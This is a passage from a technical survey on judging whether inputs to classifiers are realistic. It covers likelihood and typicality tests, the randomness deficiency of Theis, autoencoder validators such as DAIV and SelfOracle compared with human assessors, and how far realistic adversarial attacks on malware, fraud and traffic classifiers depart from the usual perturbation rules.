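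Two assumptions also limit the mathematical results. The first, made by Le Lan and Dinh, is that the density is positive everywhere. Kamkari and colleagues think it more plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap at all. If so, the true density of an SVHN house number under the CIFAR-10 distribution is zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh had already pointed out that even the slightest normally distributed noise in the data would make the density positive everywhere. The second assumption is that the data are continuous, whereas a digital image has a finite number of possible values. Relabelling these values does not change their probabilities, but the probabilities still depend on how finely the file format divides brightness and colour.

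One can reject the principle and still accept that using pixel coordinates is a choice that needs justification. Comparing two densities at the same point avoids this choice, because a change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Anyone who uses a ratio must specify the alternative to ordinary data, and Le Lan and Dinh consider it an advantage that this makes the assumption explicit.

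### The typical set

In high dimensions, the point of highest density can also be very unlike a typical sample. Take a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Its log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{3{,}072}{2}\log(2\pi) - \frac{\|x\|_2^2}{2}$$

The density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the centre, where $\|x\|_2 = 0$. But the squared length of a random sample is the sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so a typical sample is about $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55$ from the centre, and nearly all samples are between 53 and 58 from it. Their log-density is about $3{,}072/2 = 1{,}536$ nats lower than at the centre. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

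Samples nevertheless almost never fall near the centre because there is so little space there. Halving the distance from the centre, from 55 to 27.5, raises the log-density by about 1,150 nats but reduces the log-volume available at that distance by about 2,130. If the centre is a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but the samples are only noise.

The typical set consists of the inputs whose log-density is close to the average. With $H$ for the entropy, which is the average of $-\log p(x)$, an input is in the set if

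$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tolerance rather than a perturbation budget. For the normal distribution, the typical set is a thin shell at a distance of about 55 from the mean.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing whether a batch of images belongs to a model's typical set. They estimate the model's entropy from the training images and calculate how far the batch's average negative log-likelihood is from it. To set the tolerance, they repeatedly draw batches of the same size from held-out images and measure how much this difference normally varies. For a single image, the test rejects likelihoods that are either too low or too high. It detected unfamiliar images in several cases where likelihood alone had failed, but the results for the same two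 datasets could differ drastically between models.

#### Unrealistic inputs that pass

Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect a distribution whose typical set lies inside the model's own. Under the normal distribution above, a vector of 3,072 ones has a length of exactly $\sqrt{3{,}072}$ and passes the test, although real samples look like noise. Theis similarly notes that adjusting an image to make it typical under such a distribution changes only its contrast and leaves its pixels as correlated as before.

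He also considers tosses of a fair coin. Every sequence of $N$ tosses has probability $2^{-N}$, so every sequence is typical, including the one with only heads. If the coin very slightly favours heads, that sequence is the most probable. One could test for suspicious features, such as strict alternation between heads and tails, but every sequence has some feature that picks it out, so a test for all of them would reject every sequence.

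An attacker could exploit this weakness by combining noise, which lowers an image's likelihood, with blurring, which raises it. A suitable mixture could bring an adversarial image's likelihood back to the average. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises typicality, likelihood ratios and several related methods for reducing an image to one number or a few. *The Signal in the Noise* instead uses a flow to turn images back into noise and tests whether the result fits the expected distribution. Such a test could reject the list of ones, because its values do not vary as normally distributed numbers would. However, Le Lan and Dinh's exchange of two points shows that the test's outcome may depend on the flow it uses.

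### Comparing the data distribution with simpler explanations

Theis argues that probability and typicality answer the wrong question. They describe how an input would behave if it came from the data distribution $P$, when the question is whether it came from $P$ at all. He proposes a score that compares $P$ with other possible sources:

$$U(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x)$$

$K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. The first term of $U$ is approximately the number of bits needed to store $x$ with a compression program designed for $P$. If $U$ is large, some other program describes $x$ in far fewer bits, which suggests that $x$ came from another source. Information theorists call $U$ the randomness deficiency, and Theis calls it a universal critic.

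For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the first term is 1,000 for every sequence. Almost no sequence can be printed by a program much shorter than itself, so $U$ is usually near zero or below. But a short program can print 1,000 heads, and if that program is 50 bits long, $U$ is 950.

The score also has a natural scale. Rearranging the definition gives $P(x)\,2^{U(x)} = 2^{-K(x)}$. If no program is the beginning of another, adding up the right-hand side over all possible inputs gives at most 1. It follows that

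$$P\big(U(x) \ge t\big) \le 2^{-t}$$

A genuine example therefore has less than a one in a million chance of scoring 20 or more.

A blank image also fails the test. Glow gave images of a single colour 0.589 bits per dimension, which makes the first term about 1,800 bits, while a program that repeats one colour could be far shorter. Pure noise needs a long program, but its description under a model of photographs would be even longer, so it fails too. Such a model gives higher probability to images whose neighbouring pixels are related.

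The same reasoning applies to adversarial noise. If an attack shifts each of the 3,072 values of an image up or down by a fixed amount, one bit per value is enough to record the shifts, so the shortest program for the attacked image is at most about 3,072 bits longer than the one for the original. $U$ must rise if the attack lowers the log-probability by clearly more than that. The test could miss an attack that lowers it by less.

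#### Using a score that nobody can compute

No program can calculate $K$ for every input. Finding a program that outputs $x$ proves only that $K$ is no greater than that program's length. Proving that $K$ equals that length would require checking that no shorter program outputs $x$, but some shorter programs never stop, and no general method can identify them in advance.

A compression program provides such an upper limit. Theis cites a 2020 study in which Serrà and colleagues replaced $K$ with the size of a compressed file, such as a PNG, and found that the likelihood paradox virtually disappeared. Kamkari and colleagues got more mixed results with this correction. It raised the area under the ROC curve for house numbers from 6.3% to 83.5% for a flow trained on CIFAR-10, but lowered the area for CIFAR-10 images from 98.7% to 77.1% for a flow trained on house numbers. PNG files can be much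 larger than the shortest program, so the quality of the compressor matters.

The formula is still a useful guide to what a good score should do. Up to a constant, $K(x)$ equals $-\log_2 S(x)$, where $S$ is a weighted mixture of all probability distributions a computer program can represent, with more weight on simpler ones. $U$ is therefore the logarithm of a ratio between $S$ and $P$, the kind of comparison that Le Lan and Dinh recommend. They let the user choose which distribution to compare with $P$, while Theis includes every one that a program can represent.

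#### Judging several images together

This mixture penalizes a complicated alternative because the program must include a description of it. For example, the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.389 bits per dimension for images of house numbers, while one trained on house numbers needed only 2.057, a saving of about 1,000 bits per image. Describing a neural network would take far more bits than that, so one image does not justify the alternative. With enough images, the combined saving exceeds the length of the description, so Theis extends the score to batches. Similarly, a set of attacked images could reveal a shared pattern that none of them reveals alone.

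Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, apply these ideas to lossy compression, which discards some detail to save space. Theory in that field often requires the reconstructed images to have almost the same distribution as the originals. Hamdi and colleagues object that people judge individual images and could not distinguish the set of all natural photographs from a very large fixed collection of them.

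They instead require each reconstruction to satisfy every computable critic. A critic is any score $\delta$ for which $\sum_x P(x)\,2^{\delta(x)} \le 1$, so high scores are as rare for genuine data as high values of $U$. One of their critics measures the longest run of heads, which should be around ten in 1,000 fair coin tosses. People who invent a random sequence usually make the runs too short, so their sequence could fail this critic even if it had the right proportion of heads.

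Hamdi and colleagues' main result is that a compression system can in theory satisfy all these critics with the same file size and accuracy as the best systems that meet the stricter requirement on the whole distribution. Those systems need an encoder and decoder that share a source of random numbers, but a system that only has to satisfy the critics needs this only if the critics examine impractically large batches. $K$ is part of the critic, so the compression system never has to calculate it. A proof that the system satisfies the strongest possible critic also covers weaker ones, which they say include human observers.

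## Automatic validity checks compared with human judgement

Test generators, which search for inputs on which a neural network fails, may return images that belong to no class. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, contrast neural networks with ordinary software, which usually checks its input first and reports an error if the input makes no sense. A classifier has no separate check, so a meaningless image passes through the same neurons as a digit and receives a label.

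Invalid tests waste computing time, and someone has to sort through the reported failures to find the ones that matter. They also distort coverage, a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen level for at least one test. In one example from Dola and colleagues, 100 valid tests of a small digit classifier covered 36 of its 52 neurons, or 69%. Adding 100 tests that an automatic check had rejected raised coverage to 81%. Another 100 valid tests might also have raised it, but a tester who looks only at coverage has no reason to prefer valid tests.

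### Reconstruction error

The two main automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, rely on a variational autoencoder. Its encoder gives a mean and a variance for each number in an image's latent code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn at random from the distribution these define. Testers train the autoencoder on the same images as the classifier, rewarding accurate copies while keeping the codes close to a standard normal distribution.

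Because the code is much shorter than the image, the autoencoder can make good copies only by learning what the training images have in common. It should therefore copy a familiar kind of image well and an unfamiliar kind badly. The reconstruction error measures the difference between the image and its copy:

$$e(x) = \|x - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x))\|_2^2$$

The reconstruction error resembles the distance that Stutz and colleagues measured between an adversarial example and its projection onto the data manifold. The decoder's possible outputs form a low-dimensional surface, and the reconstruction is one point on it. The error is therefore at least the squared distance from the image to that surface, and it is larger if the encoder produces a poor code. But the surface only approximates the data manifold, so any meaningless images the decoder can produce will pass the check.

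Suppose an attacker adds noise to an image and the autoencoder leaves the noise out of its copy. If the noise is unrelated to the other copying errors, the reconstruction error rises by roughly the squared length of the noise. This rise is easy to notice on MNIST, where copies are good, but not on detailed photographs, where even a clean image loses much of its texture when copied.

### Two ways to set the threshold

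DAIV's decoder returns a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel, and the score is the probability of the original image under these values. To set a threshold, DAIV needs a second dataset of known anomalies, with images of the same size but from different categories. Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing as anomalies for handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 photographs for house numbers. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which falls if the threshold rejects many ordinary images or accepts many anomalies.

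The best threshold for handwritten digits separated them from clothing with an F-measure of 0.99 out of 1. That task is much easier than telling digits from spoiled digits, so the result is only weak evidence of how well DAIV would judge generated tests.

SelfOracle, originally designed for self-driving cars, needs no anomalies. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors of the training images. The tester chooses a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the share of ordinary images that the check may wrongly reject. The threshold $\theta$ then follows from the fitted density $g$:

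$$\int_\theta^\infty g(e)\,de = \alpha$$

Riccio and Tonella set $\alpha$ to 0.01%, or one image in 10,000. If the curve fits well, only about six of MNIST's 60,000 training images lie beyond the threshold, so the threshold depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape. Autoencoders also tend to reconstruct their training images better than new ones, so the real false-alarm rate may be higher than 0.01%. Calibrating the threshold on held-out images would avoid that problem.

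### Invalid tests from three generators

Dola and colleagues applied the DAIV method to three test generators and eight networks, four for MNIST and four for SVHN. Of the generators, DeepXplore lightens an image, covers part of it with a patch or alters small squares; DLFuzz adds faint noise; and DeepConcolic combines runs of the network with a symbolic analysis of its calculations. On average, DAIV classed 42% of the generated images as invalid.

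Rejection rates varied widely around the average. DAIV rejected every image from DeepConcolic. On MNIST, it rejected more than 90% of the images with DeepXplore's patches but fewer than 1% of those with altered squares.

Dola and colleagues also compared the valid and invalid tests on four measures of coverage. In 72% of the comparisons, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones. But a third of the comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests to compare. Without those comparisons, the share calculated from the published figures is about 60%. The sets also differed in size, and larger sets usually cover more neurons. The results show that coverage does not separate valid tests from invalid ones, but they do not show that an invalid test generally covers more than a valid one.

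The validity results also depended on the generative model. When Dola and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with PixelCNN++, a successor to PixelCNN, the new model rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images. The autoencoder had rejected between 36% and 46% for three of the networks and fewer than 1% for the fourth. This fits the earlier finding by Song and colleagues that PixelCNN is sensitive to faint noise. Without human judgements, no one could tell which model better matched what people would accept.

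To generate more valid tests, Dola and colleagues added the autoencoder's score to the objective that DeepXplore maximises. On MNIST, this produced 5.6 times as many valid tests from the same starting images. But they used the same autoencoder to determine which tests counted as valid, so the search may have found images that it wrongly scores as valid.

### Agreement with people

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with human judgement on images from five generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus. Sinvad changes one number at a time in an image's latent code, while Feature Perturbations alters the early layers of a generative model. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing and moves the points that control its curves. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except that DeepJanus produced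 none for ImageNet because it had no suitable way to draw the photographs. Every image was supposed to show a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza.

The 220 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Two people looked at each image, and each either chose a class or said the image did not belong to the task. In the table, "valid to people" leaves out images on which the two disagreed. The last column gives the share of valid images that still showed the intended class.

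| Dataset | Generator | Accepted by DAIV | Accepted by SelfOracle | Valid to people | Label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
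| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

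On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. The published counts suggest a less favourable conclusion. The two assessors agreed on 914 images and judged 819 of them valid, so a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with people on 90% of these images, compared with 70% for DAIV and 81% for SelfOracle.

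The validators were especially poor at finding the images that people rejected. Of these 95 images, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. All of SelfOracle's correct rejections, and 30 of DAIV's, were house numbers from DeepJanus, a group in which the validators rejected all or nearly all the images. On MNIST, neither rejected any of the 19 invalid images, but DAIV rejected 138 valid ones and SelfOracle 60.

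Riccio and Tonella trace the errors to what the autoencoders learned. MNIST digits have black backgrounds, so a slightly grey background makes the copy worse even though the digit is readable. DeepJanus drew house numbers in black and white, unlike the colour photographs in SVHN. The ImageNet autoencoders, by contrast, had learned so many edges and textures that they could copy almost anything, including jumbled pictures from Sinvad that people did not recognise as real objects. Using celebrity faces as DAIV's anomalies didn't help, because the autoencoder could copy many of them too.

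Leaving out the images that assessors disagreed on also makes the generators look better. The assessors disagreed on 134 of the 500 house numbers. Validity requires a confident label, so disagreement is a reason to doubt that an image is valid. Counting these images as invalid would lower the share of valid house numbers from 81% to 59%.

### Whether the label survives

A generated image can be valid without revealing a mistake. Test generators usually assume that the altered image keeps its original label. If the alteration changes the correct label, the classifier's new answer may be right, but the generator still reports a failure.

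On SVHN, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. With Sinvad, only 9% did, so fewer than one in ten of its reported failures were real. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did poorly because it lets the generative model's activations move outside the range seen in training, whereas Feature Perturbations does not.

Reconstruction error cannot detect a changed label, because an autoencoder trained on all ten digits can reconstruct a clear 1 as easily as a clear 5. Partly for this reason, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used 364 human assessors instead of automatic validators in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. They ran the same search over the latent codes of variational autoencoders, GANs and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion.

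The table shows the percentage of reported failures that were real, meaning that both assessors considered the image valid and it still showed the intended class. The figures are for the larger of two step sizes. A failure counts as not real if the assessors disagreed about the image, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those of Riccio and Tonella.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
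|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

The diffusion model did best on CIFAR-10 and pizzas but worst on digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that the model, originally trained on colour pictures, had difficulty adapting to greyscale digits. The autoencoder's high percentages on ImageNet come from very few tests, because the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 teddy bears and 25 of its 100 pizzas before the search began.

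### Recent tests made with diffusion models

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a tool that gives finer control over what a diffusion model changes. HyNeA attaches a small trainable network to the diffusion model. For each test, it adjusts this network until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer, while a second term in the objective limits how much the picture changes.

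HyNeA fooled the ImageNet classifiers every time, but people said the original class was still present in only 79% of the images they rated. The figure was 46% for GIFTbench, another diffusion-based tool, and 29% for Mimicry, which uses a GAN. On a realism scale from 0 to 1, HyNeA scored 0.75, compared with 0.44 for GIFTbench and 0.39 for Mimicry. The evidence is limited, since only 20 people gave valid responses and GIFTbench contributed only four images. Agreement between raters was also only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

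Weissl and colleagues also tried the Fréchet inception distance (FID) as an automatic substitute for realism ratings. FID compares the features of a whole set of generated images with those of a set of real ones. Across different settings of HyNeA, it had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, which supports using FID to tune HyNeA but not to judge a single image. However, *TestifAI* (2026), which uses the closely related kernel inception distance, reports that images people can identify and images they cannot may have equal scores.

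#### An industrial test

Reconstruction error did badly in an industrial study by Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*. A company had trained a network to find defects in power-line equipment in South Korea and wanted to know how well it would work in Canadian weather. The company used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs. Some results were too blurred to use, and others had nonsensical snowflakes. Two trained labellers agreed on 6,493 of the images and judged only 54% of those valid.

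The correlation between reconstruction error and validity was 0.02 on the industrial images and −0.09 on altered CIFAR-10 images. A useful error score should correlate strongly and negatively with validity, because invalid images should be harder to reconstruct. Ghobari and colleagues blame an autoencoder design that did not suit the industrial data. Comparing the network features of each edited photograph with those of its original worked much better on the industrial data, with a correlation of 0.78, but only 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

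Their own method, HiL-TV, therefore combines 13 measures, most of which compare an edited image with its original. A simple classifier is trained on these measures, and a person labels some of the images for which its prediction is uncertain. On the industrial images, the method reached 99% accuracy when people labelled 43% of the images. The images people labelled count as correct in that figure, so the error rate on the rest was nearly 2%. The method also needs an original for comparison, which a tool that generates images from scratch may not provide.

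### Images that people edit themselves

People can also show what a plausible image looks like by making one. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, 42 students edited 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, such as a 5 labelled as a 3, to help the network recognise them correctly. Five more people did the same with 30 quick drawings of objects. Four automatic methods then altered the same images.

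According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, people changed the digits much more than three of the four automatic methods did, even when told to make the smallest change possible. The fourth method, Revise, which searches over latent codes, made changes similar in size to people's. When the network misclassified a drawing of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the automatic methods changed a few pixels or found no solution.

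These edits can be used to test a reconstruction score on images that people considered good examples. The score divides the error of an autoencoder trained on the correct class by the error of one trained on the class the network had wrongly chosen, so lower is better. For digits, human edits scored 0.98 and the four methods scored between 1.00 and 1.04. For drawings, Revise scored best at 0.99, compared with 1.02 for human edits. The score therefore hardly distinguished a redrawn figure from one with a few altered pixels. The network's confidence in the correct class separated them clearly, at 0.94 for human edits of digits and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the methods. The researchers averaged everyone's edits of an image before scoring the result, which may complicate the comparison because averaging blurs differences between the drawings.

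### What people can and cannot judge

People can judge whether an image belongs to the task's domain and which label it should have if they know what to look for. The labellers of the power-line photographs could recognise distorted equipment but could not tell whether a cracked insulator was still visibly cracked after the edit, so Ghobari and colleagues needed the company's experts to check.

Human judgements of validity also depend on what people are asked. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses diffusion and language models to alter test images, and people confirmed the original label for 299 of 300 altered images. For driving scenes, the assessors checked separate parts of the picture. Where they reached a consensus, vehicles were preserved in every image, but pedestrians in only 11 of 13 images (84.6%). The pedestrian rate is uncertain with so few images, but an image can clearly remain a street scene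 after losing a person the car must avoid.

Many studies use less demanding checks. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists manual inspection and average distance from the original images among the usual methods. For *RBT4DNN* (2025), the co-authors themselves judged random samples of the generated images. They worked independently before combining their results, but outside assessors would have had less reason to hope that the method worked.

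Even careful assessors miss very faint noise. People judged every DLFuzz image valid on MNIST and ImageNet, and 96% on SVHN, while DAIV rejected 63% of the MNIST images. Both judgements of the MNIST images were correct, because the images still showed digits but their backgrounds were unlike those in MNIST. Riccio and Tonella suggest training validators on images with imperceptible noise so that they agree with people more often. This would reduce false alarms about readable digits, but it would also make the validators less able to detect perturbations that people cannot see.

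## When an attacker is not bound by the training distribution

The scores described so far compare an input with the training data, with a model of the data distribution, or with what people accept as part of the task. An attacker doesn't have to choose inputs that these scores rate as realistic. A spammer needs a message to pass the filter and persuade a reader, whether or not it resembles earlier email. Some researchers want to concentrate on attacks that real adversaries have a reason to use, while others argue that any input can turn up once somebody profits from sending it.

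### Attacks that somebody has a reason to use

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that most defences against adversarial examples protect against an attacker who does not exist. Usually, the attacker is given a random image and may change it only within a small perturbation budget. They found these rules in well over fifty papers and compared them with situations in which someone has a motive to fool a machine. The table sorts these situations by what the attacker has to preserve.

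| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given input | None that Gilmer and colleagues found convincing |
| The content of a given input | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match, which viewers will watch even if the picture is cropped |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A disguise that has to fool a face-recognition camera without alarming a guard |
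| A certain kind of content or function | Spam that must still advertise something, or malware that must still run |
| Nothing | Any input that unlocks a stolen phone |

Only the first row fits the usual rules. Even an attacker with a motive may have easier means. Many papers describe a stop sign with subtle changes that make a self-driving car misread it. Making such a sign takes expertise, and the sign may not work on the car's actual system. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over takes neither skill nor luck, and that cars must cope with missing signs anyway.

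An attacker can also send ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences raise the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They altered only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change. The digits stayed readable, but the network misclassified all of them. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six attempts. These images are valid but unrealistic as members of MNIST, and the network's robustness to changes of up to 0.3 did not extend to them.

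Real attackers seldom use gradients. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) write that the usual explanation is that easier methods work, but they found an exception in Gmail. Gmail uses a neural network to identify the type of each attachment so that the right malware scanner can examine it. Changing 13 bytes of a file misled this network in 90% of cases. The researchers developed a defence, which Google has since deployed. Against this defence, even an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

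### Improbable inputs that become common

Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations, held that adversarial images do not describe "possible worlds" because they come from outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reply that manipulated images are still possible. They concede that noise with such specific properties is unlikely to arise by chance. But adversarial images have fooled classifiers even after being printed and photographed, so people can place them in the world deliberately.

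*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a postal service that uses a neural network to read handwritten digits and pays the sender €5 for each item that goes to the wrong address. The network reads a 0 surrounded by stray dots as a 5. Such a 0 might never appear in ordinary post, but a sender who discovers the error can put the same dots on hundreds of parcels. Those parcels are then part of the data distribution, but a density model trained on last year's post would still give the dotted 0 a very low probability.

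Freiesleben adds that attackers may or may not want their inputs to be close to the data. A realistic input is harder to notice, but this helps the attacker only if somebody is checking the inputs.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, dissents within the paper. He argues that security depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily and repeat them, and that the volume of the region where a model fails matters little in most cases. For example, a single gradient step from an image leads to one particular point. The set of all such points has zero volume, but most undefended models fail there with very high probability.

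Goodfellow would instead weigh errors by how often attackers are present. If attacks make up a share $p$ of all inputs, a model's overall error rate is

$$E(p) = (1-p)\,e_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,e_{\text{attacked}}$$

In the comparison he cites, one defended model was better than an undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. Another defended model was not the best choice at any value of $p$. The calculation assumes that attackers keep to the perturbation budget used in the test, an assumption his co-authors doubt.

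#### Costs and profits

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace the perturbation budget with the attacker's finances. They consider a fraud detector that sees the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. No distance can settle whether a change from an Android phone to an iPhone is small, but the change has a price. The attacker's utility is the gain $g$ from the altered record $x'$ minus the cost $c$ of turning the original record $x$ into it, and the attack goes ahead only if this exceeds a chosen margin $\tau$:

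$$g(x') - c(x, x') \ge \tau$$

If every altered version of a record brings the same gain, this amounts to a spending limit of $g - \tau$, which differs from record to record. If disguising a payment costs $300, for example, a thief would do it for a payment of $2,000 but not for one of $200. Kireev and colleagues found that defences that treat all records as equally important can be weaker against attackers who target the most valuable ones. A defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a system that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands those with higher ones.

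When calculating an attack's payoff, the attacker can also subtract the expected loss from being caught. The monetary value of making an input look realistic is then the amount by which it reduces that loss, which is zero if nobody checks the inputs.

The two sides are closer than it first appears, because neither relies on how probable the altered stop sign was before the attacker arrived. Gilmer and colleagues object to the subtly altered sign because knocking the sign over achieves the same thing with less effort.

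### Feasibility

An attacker can send only inputs that can exist. This hardly restricts attacks that use image files, since almost any grid of pixel values makes a valid file. But many other classifiers receive a list of features computed from an object, such as a program or a record of network traffic, and some lists match no possible object. *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (Dyrmishi, 2024) gives an example from credit scoring, where a customer's average number of transactions per month cannot exceed the total number.

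Network traffic has similar constraints. If a record lists 10 connections with 500 bytes each, the total must be 5,000 bytes. An attack that follows the gradient might raise the total to 5,010 without changing the other two numbers. The altered record is very close to a real one, but no traffic could produce it. A record of 1,000 connections with 500 bytes each and a total of 500,000 is consistent, even if nothing like it appears in the training set.

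In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues distinguish the feature space from the problem space, which contains the objects themselves. (Their feature space holds the classifier's inputs, whereas the earlier sections used the term for a network's activations.) If $\varphi$ computes the features of an object $z$ and $f$ is the classifier, the attacker needs a sequence $T$ of changes to the object such that

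$$f(\varphi(T(z))) = t$$

where $t$ is the class the attacker wants. It may be easy to calculate which features would produce that answer. There is usually no way to turn those features back into a program, because $\varphi$ has no inverse. Editing the program to change one feature also tends to change others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" sets four requirements for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes; in some programs, for example, an attacker can add code but not remove any. The altered object must keep the behaviour that matters. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. The changes must also survive any processing before classification, such as a step that deletes unused code. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically,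 so researchers run both on a set of tests. Plausibility is harder to check automatically and often needs a human judge.

This list does not include distance from the training set, and even distance from the original object may be irrelevant. As Nasr and colleagues explain, malware with 1,000 altered bytes is still valid malware if it does its harm, since no person judges it by looking at the file. They count changed bytes only to compare defences and to show how few changes can mislead a model. Kireev and colleagues do not even require the altered record to keep its true class. They count a record as a threat if it is feasible and affordable and achieves the attacker's goal.

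### Training on unrealistic examples

Realistic attacks are slow to run, so defenders would like to train on faster, unrealistic ones. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this protects against realistic attacks on text, malware and traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the unrealistic ones.

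For text, the realistic attacks were TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words with synonyms, and the unrealistic attack misspells words. A proofreading program caught 87.4% of the misspelled texts but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. For botnets, the realistic attack was FENCE, which keeps traffic features consistent with one another. For malware, it was AIMED, which alters the file itself and runs the result to check that it still works. The unrealistic attack for both botnets and malware was projected gradient descent, and none of its examples satisfied the known constraints on traffic or program files.

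The table shows the share of realistic adversarial examples that each model classified correctly.

| Task | Realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
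| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Botnet "Neris" | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet "Rbot" | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet "Virut" | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For botnets, the easily generated examples protected the models completely against FENCE. Neris is the most informative case, because FENCE had little success against the other two models even without a defense. For text, misspelled examples gave between 12% and 56% of the improvement that TextFooler's examples gave. For malware, the easily generated examples gave almost no improvement.

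More training on unrealistic examples did not close the gap. No model trained on misspelled text for 20 passes matched the models trained on TextFooler's examples for five. Increasing the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 had no effect.

#### When the cheap examples helped

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help if they change an input in the same direction as the realistic attack, move it a similar distance and alter the same features. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. For distance they used a ratio:

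$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{\|x' - x\|_2}{\|x^* - x\|_2}$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one, and $x^*$ the nearest original example that the model correctly assigns to the class the attacker wants.

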